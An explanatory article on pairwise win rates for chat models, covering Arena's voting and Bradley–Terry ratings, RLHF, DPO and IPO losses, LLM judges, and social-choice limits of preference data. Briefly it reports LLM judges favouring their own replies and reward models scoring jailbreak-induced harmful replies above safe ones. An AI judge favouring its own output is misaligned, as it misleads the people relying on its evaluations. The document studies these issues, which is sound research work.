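# Win rates as a training and evaluation signal for chat models: what pairwise preferences measure and what they miss

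## How win rates are collected, calculated and used

A win rate is the percentage of side-by-side comparisons in which one chat model's reply beats another's. A judge, either a person or another language model, reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. This method doesn't require an answer key, so it works for requests that have no single correct reply, such as a wedding toast. Win rates appear on public leaderboards, and companies use them to help decide which version of a model to release. The comparisons behind them also supply data for training chat models on human preferences.

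The votes behind a win rate record which reply won but not by how much. Voters respond to length and style as well as substance, and they usually vote before acting on the advice or running the code.

### One vote, from prompt to record

The best-known source of such votes is Arena, a free public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. University researchers opened it in spring 2023, and a company now runs it. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a user types any prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the user votes for one of the answers. The site reveals the names only after the vote, and it draws a new pair of models for the next prompt. *Chatbot Arena*, a 2024 paper by the site's founders (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues), describes two more buttons, "tie" and "both are bad", for users who cannot decide. Users can also keep chatting with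 the pair until they see a winner.

Arena counts a vote only if the models were anonymous when it was cast, according to its *FAQ*. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* also lists filters that remove votes on replies that give away a model's identity and, since September 2025, votes from users whose voting looks statistically arbitrary. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats, which the site converts into battles partway through. Those voters favoured the reply on the left, so Arena now estimates that bias and removes it from the ratings.

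A basic ranking needs only the names of the two models compared in each vote and the winner. LMArena published its ranking code in December 2025 with an example that loads just these three columns from a public dataset of votes, though the dataset contains more. The three columns don't show why a user preferred a reply or how strongly, so a vote for a slightly warmer reply looks the same as a vote against a reply with a dangerous error.

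### A win rate against one opponent

If a model wins $w$ of $n$ comparisons, its win rate is $\hat{p} = w/n$. Interpreting a win rate requires knowing the opponent and the prompts. For example, 70% against a model from 2023 is a very different result from 70% against the current leader. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using a fixed baseline opponent when comparing several models by win rate.

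The same guide recommends the Wilson score interval for the uncertainty. Unlike the simplest textbook interval, it stays reliable when the win rate is close to 0 or 1:

$$\frac{w + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n + z^2}\sqrt{\frac{w(n-w)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

Here $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If a model wins 53% of 100 comparisons, the interval runs from 43% to 62%, which is too wide to tell whether the model is better than its opponents. With the same win rate over 1,000 comparisons, it runs from 49.9% to 56.1%, which still just includes 50%, so the lead could be chance. It takes about 10,000 comparisons to narrow the interval to between 52% and 54%. Leads at the top of a leaderboard are small, so establishing them takes many votes.

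### Ratings for many models

Comparing every model with one fixed opponent is impractical at Arena's size. The text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. That makes about 91,000 possible pairs, many of which can never have been compared because Arena retires old models from battle. Raw win rates would also mislead, since a model paired mostly with strong opponents will lose more often than an equally good one paired with weak ones.

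Arena's answer is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor one score and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores. With ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$ on the scale familiar from chess:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Fitting the model means finding the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. The ratings can then be used to predict win rates for pairs that were never compared. Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons, and B beats C in 60%. Each result corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1, or a rating gap of about 70 points. The gaps add up and the odds multiply, so A should beat C at odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. This prediction assumes that preferences combine in this way, and a real population of voters can violate that assumption. Whether the scores also measure how strongly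 people prefer one reply is a separate question.

Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every model's rating would not change them. The 10 and the 400 in the formula are also conventions. Evaluma's *Ranking Models by Head-to-Head Dominance*, the documentation of a separate rating tool, explains that they make a 400-point gap correspond to odds of 10 to 1. Arena describes its own rescaling, multiplying by 400 and adding 1000, as purely cosmetic.

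Zheng, Sheng and colleagues launched the site with Elo ratings (*Chatbot Arena*, 2023). Elo, which is used in chess, updates ratings after each game, so the final numbers depend partly on the order of play. In December 2023 LMSYS, the research group then behind the site, announced a change to Bradley–Terry, which fits all the votes at once, and found the new ratings much more stable (LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena*, 2023). Arena now also weights the votes so that pairs shown more often do not distort the result. It extends the same model to estimate and subtract the effect of length and formatting, which it calls style control.

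The November board shows what the ratings mean in practice. Arena (2026) listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1527 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 seventh at 1503. Put the 24-point gap into the formula and $10^{-24/400}$ comes to about 0.87, so the leader's predicted win rate is $1/1.87$, or about 53 in 100. Other gaps on the same board look like this:

| Opponent of the first-placed model | Rating | Gap | Leader's predicted wins in 100 |
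|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 1520 | 7 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (7th) | 1503 | 24 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1436 | 91 | 63 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1305 | 222 | 78 |

Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model rated more than 200 points below the best model on the leaderboard, should still win about one in five comparisons against that model.

### Intervals and ties

Each rating has a 95% confidence interval, whose width depends largely on the number of votes. In a slightly earlier copy of Arena's board, the leader was rated 1526 ± 10 on 4,273 votes, and the sixth-placed model 1503 ± 3 on 84,375 votes. Those intervals do not overlap. The order of the leader and the third-placed model, rated 1511 ± 6, is less clear, because the leader could be as low as 1516 and the third-placed model as high as 1517.

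Since November 2025 Arena has turned such overlaps into a "rank spread", the best and worst rank that a model could hold given everyone's intervals. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number whose upper ends exceed its lower end. For the leader the spread ran from 1 to 3, and Arena treats models with overlapping spreads as tied. (The intervals cover only the luck of the draw in a finite number of votes. They would be just as narrow if every voter shared the same bad habit.)

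The basic Bradley–Terry formula allows only a win or a loss, so ties in single votes have to be handled separately. One common solution, which evaluma's tool uses, counts a tie as half a win for each side. A "both are bad" vote is harder to score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a repackaged set of Arena votes, scores a tie as 0.5 but a "both are bad" vote as 0, the same as a loss.

Leaving out ties changes the results. Arena also publishes a version of the text board without ties, in which the leader has 3,309 votes instead of 4,273, so about 23% of its comparisons ended without a winner. The gap between first and seventh place grows from 24 points to 30, which raises the leader's predicted wins against the seventh-place model from 53 in 100 to 54. The change is small, but some of the other 47 users in "53 in 100" had no preference, so the figure doesn't mean that they all preferred the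 rival.

### Choosing which version to release

Votes determine public rankings, but developers also use them to evaluate models before release. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer may enter several variants of an unreleased model under anonymous labels. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes for each, unless the developer withdraws it first, and sends the results to the developer privately. If the developer then releases that model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. Arena tells users that their feedback affects how developers refine and release models.

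Developers can run similar contests on their own products. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users the current model and others a candidate, then compares how the two groups react, for instance how often they click thumbs-up. The company can also show one user a reply from each model and ask which they prefer. Only the second method produces a win rate in the strict sense, but a company can use either to decide whether to release the candidate.

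### Training on preference pairs

The third use changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first collect pairs: a model writes two replies to a prompt, and a person marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. They then train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and outputs a single number $r(x, y)$. The training uses the Bradley–Terry idea again. For each pair, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser, the developers adjust the network to reduce

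$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the score difference into a probability of winning. A leaderboard fits one score per model; a reward model learns to produce one score per reply, including replies that no person has ever seen. In the last step the chat model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty usually keeps the chat model from drifting too far from where it started, since the reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data.

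Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It works on the chosen and rejected replies directly, raising the probability of the first relative to the second. The comparison is with a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

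The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the method holds the model to the frozen copy. The formula has the same form as the one for reward models, but uses the change in a reply's log-probability in place of its score.

A preference dataset can come from a small number of people. Chiang and colleagues report that HH, a preference dataset from Anthropic, has 338,704 conversations from 143 users, while Arena had 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users as of January 2024.

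### Models in place of voters

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that reads both replies and picks the better one. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) presents such judges as a scalable way to approximate human preferences. Two widely used benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, combine a judge with a fixed set of prompts and a fixed opponent, and a new model's score is its win rate against that opponent. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) uses the same design with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the opponent. It calculates confidence intervals by refitting the ratings on 100 random resamples of the comparisons, a method called bootstrapping.

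Using an LLM as the judge makes the test cheap and easy to repeat, but the result then depends on the judge's preferences. In September 2026, Arena reported that LLM judges prefer their own replies 70% more often than human voters do.

Arena introduced AutoEval on 30 July 2026 to rate models before enough votes arrive. It trains a reward model on millions of its users' votes, samples real prompts, each with another model's reply, and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both replies, and Arena converts the score difference into the probability that one reply would beat the other. That probability enters the usual rating calculation as a "soft" vote, alongside human votes on other models. Producing a ranking this way takes under an hour.

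To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and rated models that came out later. Its ranking correlated with the human ranking at above 0.98, but this is less informative than the results on head-to-head pairs, because a small model and a flagship can be 200 points apart and are easy to put in order. On pairs, AutoEval picked the better model more than 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15. That is accurate enough to shortlist candidates, but not to decide first place on the November board, where the top two models were 7 points apart.

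### Why developers chose comparisons

Arena asks users only which reply is better. Its founders considered asking for a score out of ten, which looks more informative, but Chiang and colleagues explain that it is difficult to hold so many users to a consistent grading standard.

People use rating scales differently. One rater gives a decent answer a 6 and another gives it a 9. If they rate different models, the averages partly reflect who did the rating. In a comparison, the same person judges both replies, so the rater's generosity or harshness cancels out. Choosing is also less work than scoring. A user reading two explanations of a tax rule can often tell which is clearer without knowing what a 7 should look like, though researchers have had to test how far this advantage holds up against careful scoring. The lower effort is useful in itself for a free website that depends on volunteers'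 votes.

Chiang and colleagues found that the votes agreed well with expert raters' judgments, which is some evidence that the votes are sound. But a vote doesn't record what the user meant by "better". One user may vote for accuracy and another for a friendly tone, and the calculation counts both votes simply as wins.

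## Why a large improvement counts no more than a small one

Suppose a developer compares two models, A and B, on 1,000 prompts. B's reply is better on 990 of them, by 0.1 units of value each, perhaps because its sentences are a little tidier. On the other 10, B's reply is worse by 100 units each, because it recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. B's win rate is 99%, but its wins add up to 99 units and its losses to 1,000, so switching from A to B lowers the total value by 901 units.

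On Arena's scale, a 99% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 800 points. That is more than three times the gap between the best model on the November leaderboard and IBM's small Granite model.

More generally, let B win a share $p$ of the prompts by $g$ units on average and lose the rest by $l$ units on average. The average change per prompt is then

$$p\,g - (1-p)\,l$$

and B is the better model only if $l/g$ is smaller than $p/(1-p)$. The win rate supplies $p$ and leaves $g$ and $l$ unknown. At 99%, the average loss has to be more than 99 times the average win before the result reverses, which takes an extreme case like the one above. At 53%, the rate that Arena's ratings predict for its leader against the seventh-placed model, losses only 13% larger than the wins are enough (ignoring ties).

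### What a common unit requires

The example assumes that one unit can measure both a tidier sentence and a dangerous dose. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives four conditions on a developer's preferences between whole models under which such a unit exists. The developer can compare any two models, the preferences don't run in circles, mixing both models with the same third one doesn't reverse the preference, and small changes in a model don't cause sudden jumps in preference (continuity). If all four hold, each reply $y$ to each prompt $x$ can be given a value $r(x, y)$ such that the developer prefers whichever model has the higher expected total.

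These values are not unique. Another set, $r'$, represents the same preferences whenever

$$r'(x, y) = a\,r(x, y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0$$

The constant $b(x)$ can differ from prompt to prompt because it cancels when two models answer the same prompt, so nobody has to decide whether a good poem is worth more than a good tax answer. But the factor $a$ must be the same for every prompt. Multiplying the values by ten on medical prompts only would leave the result of every pairwise comparison unchanged, but it could change which model has the higher total. A common unit therefore fixes how much an improvement on one prompt counts relative to an improvement on another.

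Some people would refuse to set such a rate because they think no number of tidier sentences makes up for one poisoned patient. Their preferences violate the continuity condition, so the figure of 901 is meaningless for them, though B is still clearly the worse model.

### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum's main theorem is that no algorithm given only ordinal comparisons can always pick the most preferred of the available models. Ordinal comparisons record which reply is better, but not by how much.

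1. Take two models that differ on only two prompts. Model 1 gives better advice about a drug dose, and Model 2 writes a better cover letter.
2. Take two people who agree on both of those judgments but weigh the prompts differently. A nurse values the better dose advice at 100 units and the better letter at 0.2, so she prefers Model 1 overall. A recruiter values them at 0.1 and 5, so he prefers Model 2.
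3. Ask each of them to label as many pairs of replies as you like. They agree on every pair, so they produce identical datasets.
4. An algorithm that receives identical data returns the same model. Whichever one it returns, either the nurse or the recruiter gets the wrong model.

Collecting more labels doesn't help, since the third step holds for any number of them. The theorem covers RLHF and DPO, as well as later methods that adjust for strength of preference but estimate it from ordinal labels. The problem would remain even if one perfectly consistent rater gave every label, so it doesn't come from disagreement between people. Whitfill and Slocum consider a single developer, and the nurse and the recruiter stand for two developers the algorithm might be serving, but the labels don't determine which.

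The theorem shows that ordinal methods can't always choose well, but not how often they fail. If one model is at least as good as the other on every prompt and better on some, comparisons are enough to identify it. The problem arises only when each model is better on some prompts. Such trade-offs seem to be common in training. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run, 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with.

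A developer also may not have to measure every improvement. Knowing the importance of each prompt would remove this obstacle, because the algorithm could then distinguish the nurse's case from the recruiter's. But two replies to the same medical question may differ by a comma or by a decimal point in the dose, and a single weight for the whole prompt treats those differences alike. Distinguishing them requires information about each pair, such as how much a rater would pay for the better reply, which Whitfill and Slocum later collected.

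### The case for win rates

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that some form of win rate is the only evaluation pairwise data alone can justify. In their setup, the model under test and an opponent reply to prompts drawn from some source, and a judge prefers one reply to the other with some probability. They then set two conditions that any score for the model must meet.

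The first condition, preference-consistency, applies to the simplest case, with one prompt and one possible reply from each side. Here the score must rise whenever the judge becomes more likely to prefer the model's reply. Without this condition, a model could earn a high score by giving only replies that people reject.

The other condition, prevalence-consistency, requires the score on a mixture to be the average of the scores on its parts, weighted by their shares. If 70% of the prompts are about code and 30% about cooking, the overall score must be 0.7 times the code score plus 0.3 times the cooking score. The same rule applies to the mix of replies the model writes and to the mix the opponent writes. A model's accuracy at ranking a fixed list of replies is a popular measure, but it breaks the rule because the model might almost never write those replies.

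Zhang and Ranganath proved that a score meets both conditions only if it has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[\,h\big(P(y \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The score is an average over prompts and pairs of replies, one from the model and one, $y_0$, from the opponent. Each pair contributes a function $h$ of the probability that the judge prefers the model's reply. The first condition fixes the score in the simplest case, and the second makes the score in every other case a weighted average of scores from simple cases. The function $h$ can be any function that always increases. If it leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate. Zhang and Ranganath call the general version the h-win rate.

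The choice of $h$ can change the ranking. Suppose model C has a 75% chance of beating the opponent on each of two prompts, while model D has a 99% chance on one and 50% on the other. By ordinary win rate C is slightly ahead, 75% to 74.5%. If $h$ converts probabilities to log-odds, D is far ahead, 2.30 to 1.10. Both scores satisfy the conditions, so the theorem doesn't single out the familiar percentage. (RLHF corresponds to the log-odds version, provided that the Bradley–Terry model describes the judge correctly.)

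No choice of $h$ recovers the size of an improvement, though. In the 1,000-prompt example, a judge who always picks the more valuable reply prefers B with probability 1 on 990 prompts and with probability 0 on the other 10. If the sizes were swapped, so that B won 990 times by 100 units and lost 10 times by 0.1, B would be better by 98,999 units instead of worse by 901, but every probability, and therefore every h-win rate, would stay the same. Real judges waver more when two replies are close in value, but how much that wavering reveals about the size of the difference is a disputed empirical question.

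So the two theorems are compatible. Zhang and Ranganath identified what comparisons can support when a developer has no other information, and Whitfill and Slocum showed that this may be too little to choose the right model. Both results allow the same partial remedy, which is to change how often each prompt is tested. The nurse cares 500 times as much about the dose as about the letter. If she draws the dose question 500 times as often, Model 1, which she prefers, will have the higher ordinary win rate. But she has to supply the figure of 500, because no number of comparisons between replies would produce it.

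Zhang and Ranganath proved that if the Bradley–Terry model holds and a model can learn to give the best available reply to every prompt, all versions of the win rate have the same winner, regardless of $h$. Such a model never has to give a worse reply to one prompt to improve its reply to another. Real models do have to make such trade-offs, because their capacity is limited and preference training usually keeps them close to where they started.

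### Several situations behind the same 50%

As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a 50% win rate can come from a population that is indifferent between two replies or from one that splits evenly between strong opposing preferences. With one comparison per person, no analysis can tell these cases apart. Their survey also covers results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured.

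An evenly split vote can also hide a large difference in value. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, constructed cases of this kind. In a simple one, one fifth of users would gain 1 unit from reply P and nothing from reply Q, while the other four fifths would gain 0.1 units from Q and nothing from P. Everyone votes with some noise, so users with 1 unit at stake pick their better reply 99% of the time and users with 0.1 at stake only 62% of the time. Out of 100 votes, P gets about 20 from the first group and 30 from the second, or about half the total, although its average value is 0.2 units per user, against 0.08 for Q.

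Gölz and colleagues also proved limits on the damage, so their paper partly defends voting. At the noise level in this example, with one vote per user and many options, no way of counting votes can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average value. Ranking by Bradley–Terry scores, as Arena does, guarantees at least 16%. Both figures are worst cases and assume that values lie between 0 and 1. The 16% guarantee also assumes that the two models in each comparison are drawn independently. For some other ways of pairing models, they found no lower limit.

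Even when all voters agree, their votes don't show how good the replies are. Two replies that both deserve 9 out of 10 split the votes evenly, and so do two that both deserve 1. A reward model trained on such votes might therefore give a score of 3.2 to an excellent reply or to the least bad of several useless ones. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) proposes letting raters reject every reply. The model then learns the log-odds of choosing a reply over rejecting them all, so a positive score means the reply is acceptable and a negative score means it isn't.

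A binary label doesn't record whether the two replies were both good or both poor. Experiments disagree about how much this matters in training. In *AIR* (2025), pairs whose replies scored 9 and 7 produced better models than pairs that scored 3 and 1. The researchers attribute this to noisier choices between poor replies. The effect was much weaker in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), where, with 2,000 training pairs, high-quality pairs did slightly better than low-quality ones on one base model and slightly worse on another. But the two replies in each of those pairs had identical scores, so there was little to learn from either set. The *AIR* comparison is closer to ordinary preference training.

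### What ties and "both are bad" votes mean

Arena's two extra buttons, "tie" and "both are bad", recover some of this information. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed about 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, of which 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". They assume that each voter has a threshold of acceptable quality and votes "both are bad" when even the better reply falls below it. Under this model, "both are bad" is the only one of the four buttons that records an absolute judgment.

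A tie is harder to interpret. Rating systems generally treat one as evidence that two models are equally strong, and move their ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this on three sets of Arena votes in which 30–40% of battles were ties. (That share suggests that they counted both "tie" and "both are bad" votes as ties.) They predicted each battle from the ratings so far, then updated the ratings. When they skipped the updates for ties, predictions improved by a relative 1–3%, even though they still had to predict ties. Skipping the same number of updates at random brought no improvement.

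Draws seem to depend more on the prompt than on how closely matched the models are. In a sample of 3,000 battles that GPT-4.1 labelled for difficulty and subjectivity, draws were 37% more likely than usual on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference. A draw between two models that both name the right capital city is hardly evidence that they are equally good at anything harder.

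*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Across pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes, ties were more common when the two models were closely matched, with a correlation of −0.575 between tie rate and margin of victory. The two findings could both be right, because the prompt may largely decide whether a single battle ends in a draw, while over hundreds of battles the differences between prompts average out and the effect of how closely the models are matched becomes visible.

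The way analysts count ties affects their results. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that votes in battles between versions of the same model are more one-sided than the Bradley–Terry model predicts, as if the score gap were 37% larger than it is. The excess falls to 19% when ties count as half a win for each side, as they do on Arena. Chen and colleagues also give each side half a win for a "both are bad" vote, so two useless replies count the same as two excellent ones in their ratings.

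Keeping "both are bad" votes separate creates a different problem, because voters' threshold for calling both responses bad changes over time. Chen and colleagues found that, for pairs of unchanged models such as dated snapshots, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that voters had judged often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The increase also appeared within the same voters over time, and it remained after controls for the language, topic and difficulty of prompts. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. People kept choosing the same winners but became harder to satisfy, probably because they had grown used to better models, though the data can't distinguish higher standards from closer reading. The log also contains no prompt text, so the controls may have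 missed some change in what people asked.

According to the site's ratings, an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against an average model from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site barely changed, going from 19.4% at the start to 20.6% at the end.

Chen and colleagues suggest that sites keep some unchanged models in circulation, measure the drift in their results, and subtract it from the other models' results. When they tried this on 18 models, the average monthly gain dropped from 1.40 points to 0.19. They also recommend asking, for every pair, which reply is better and whether each is acceptable. The second question would distinguish two good replies from two bad ones, but a narrow win between two acceptable replies would still look the same as a wide one.

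## Whether vote frequencies reveal strength of preference

One objection to votes is that they don't record how much better one reply is than another. A common answer is that many votes on the same pair might show this, even though a single vote doesn't. If 95% of people choose reply A over reply B, A is presumably much better, and if only 52% do, the two are presumably close. RLHF and DPO both rely on this idea, because they infer their scores from choices alone.

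### From frequencies to scores

Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the score difference, with $p$ as the chance that A beats B, gives

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A. It is 0.08 for a 52% majority and 2.94 for a 95% majority, so under the model, an improvement that wins 95% of votes is 37 times as large as one that wins 52%.

These differences add up, just as Arena's rating gaps do. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7. The log-odds of 0.41 and 0.85 sum to about 1.25, so under the Bradley–Terry model A must beat C with probability about 0.78. If preferences only had to be free of cycles, any probability above one half would be allowed.

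Vote frequencies can reveal strength of preference under some conditions. Suppose all voters value the replies alike but misjudge each one by a random amount. These errors often hide a small difference in value but rarely a large one, so the better reply wins more often when the difference is larger. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if the errors are independent and follow the same reasonably shaped distribution for every reply, the fitted scores rank the replies by average value.

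A vote frequency measures how reliably voters can tell which reply is better, which depends on how easy the difference is to see. Whitfill and Slocum compare two improvements that would each win nearly 100% of votes: correcting an obvious spelling error, and replacing dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate advice. The Bradley–Terry model scores them as equally large. If the medical error were harder to spot, such as a wrong but plausible dose, the reply containing it might win half the votes.

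Whitfill and Slocum also point out that most preference datasets contain only one vote per pair, so there is no frequency to convert into strength of preference. A reward model can partly make up for this by pooling similar pairs. If voters choose the better-organised reply in 70% of a thousand different pairs, the model can learn that rate without seeing any pair twice. But it still learns only a frequency, so it treats the typo and the medical advice as equally important.

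Whitfill and Slocum compared scores inferred from votes with the amounts raters said they would pay for the better reply. The scores' squared error was more than twice that of a model trained on the amounts. That model had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of label it was tested on, but the gap should have been small if votes already reflected strength of preference.

### Unanimous votes in DPO and IPO

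As $p$ approaches 1, the log-odds grow without limit, so no finite score difference fits a pair on which everyone agrees. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out what this does to training. Where the Bradley–Terry model holds, the chat model that DPO aims for satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi^*(y_w)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}\; e^{-(r_w - r_l)/\beta}$$

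If 80% of voters choose the winner and $\beta$ is 1, the last factor is 0.25, so training cuts the losing reply's probability relative to the winner's to a quarter of its earlier value. If everyone chooses the winner, the factor is zero for every value of $\beta$, so $\beta$ has no effect, although it should hold the model near its starting point.

Votes can also easily be unanimous when preferences are not. If 80% of people would choose a reply, three voters will all choose it about half the time. In a dataset with one vote per pair, every pair is unanimous, so DPO's loss favors eliminating a reply with a typo as strongly as one with a dangerous dose. Log-odds overstate small gains even when votes are not unanimous. Raising a reply's chance of winning from 99% to 99.3% adds about as much to its score as raising it from 50% to 60%.

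Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF should suffer less from this because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores from growing towards infinity. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks that protection.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the winning probability itself, which can't exceed 1. In training, IPO minimises

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

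DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two logarithms widens, while IPO's loss is lowest when the gap equals $1/(2\beta)$ and rises beyond that. If two replies start out equally likely and voters always choose the same one, DPO moves that reply's probability towards 100% at any $\beta$, while IPO stops at 62% when $\beta$ is 1 and at 99.3% when $\beta$ is 0.1. Azar and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small simulation with three replies and one vote on each pair. At every $\beta$ they tried, DPO gave all the probability to the reply that had won both its comparisons.

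However, IPO uses the same target for every pair, so it limits how far a unanimous vote can move the model whether the preference is trivial or important.

The limit also means that IPO can reach a perfect loss and still leave the worse reply more likely if the model started out strongly favouring it, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves.

 

Suppose the starting model is 7.4 times as likely to write the rejected reply as the chosen one. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a model that meets IPO's target exactly is still 2.7 times as likely to write the rejected reply.

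The benefit was smaller in later experiments than the theory suggests. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. IPO kept the models closer to their starting point than DPO did. It was also less prone to over-optimization, in which the win rate rises at first and then falls as training moves the model further from that point. With IPO, the fall almost disappeared in the largest model, which had 6.9 billion parameters, but remained in the two smaller ones.

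In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned each method separately before comparing them. On the same summarisation task, IPO's summaries won 91.4% of comparisons and DPO's 91.2%. With a larger model on Arena-Hard, IPO won 19.1% and DPO 19.0%. Careful tuning and short training runs probably prevent much of the overfitting that worried Azar and colleagues.

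### When voters want different things

A frequency can also reflect disagreement between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant makes a reply worth 1 unit less to 95% of users and 50 units more to the other 5%. Mentioning it then adds 1.55 units per user on average. Yet the reply without the grant wins 95% of the votes, because each user's vote counts equally however slight the preference, and the Bradley–Terry model scores that reply 2.94 higher.

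Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects votes but is missing from the training data, such as a voter's income. They proved that, with hidden context, Bradley–Terry scores rank replies by Borda count, which is a reply's average chance of beating the others. This is because, when all pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting scores predict exactly as many wins for each reply as it actually had. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the scores rank replies by their actual wins.

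Suppose a user asks for feedback on a poem, and the model can give a blunt, a gentle or a vague reply. Sixty percent of voters rank them blunt, gentle, vague, and 40% rank them gentle, vague, blunt. The blunt reply beats each of the others 60 to 40. But the gentle reply beats the vague one 100 to 0, so it has the highest average win rate, 70% against 60% for the blunt reply. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of Borda counting, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head to head.

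The gentle reply may still be the better choice, since nobody ranked it last. But it leads only because the data include the vague reply, which nobody ranked first. If the developer had left that reply out, the blunt one would have won.

Siththaranjan and colleagues measured an effect of hidden context in HH, Anthropic's preference dataset, where some votes went to the more helpful reply and others to the more harmless one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chat model into a harmful reply. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness votes scored the harmful reply above the safe one on 3.7% of these prompts. A model trained on both kinds of votes did so on 25.1%. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each reply and judged the reply by the bottom of its range, which penalises replies that voters disagree about. This cut the rate to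 13.4%, but accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

Borda counting gives little weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the low-income students. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that favoring whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

### Distortion and Nash learning

Gölz and colleagues measure how much value users can lose in this way. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value that any permitted model could give users to the average value they get from the model that training produces. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the value that was possible.

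In this setup, each user values every reply between 0 and 1 and chooses $X$ over $Y$ with probability $\sigma\big(s\,(u_X - u_Y)\big)$, where $s$ is a constant that sets how sharply users distinguish between replies. This noise helps reveal strength of preference because users who hardly care vote almost at random. This is why one fifth of the users could hold the other four fifths to a tie in the earlier example of replies P and Q.

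But nobody can vote for a reply more than 100% of the time, so a majority with a mild preference can still outvote a minority with a strong one. Suppose that 75% of students value a shorter reply that omits the grant at 0.2, and 25% value the grant information at 1. With $s = 5$, the shorter reply gets 55 votes in 100. Its average value across all students is 0.15, compared with 0.25 for the reply that includes the grant, so choosing the reply with more votes gives students 60% of the value they could have had.

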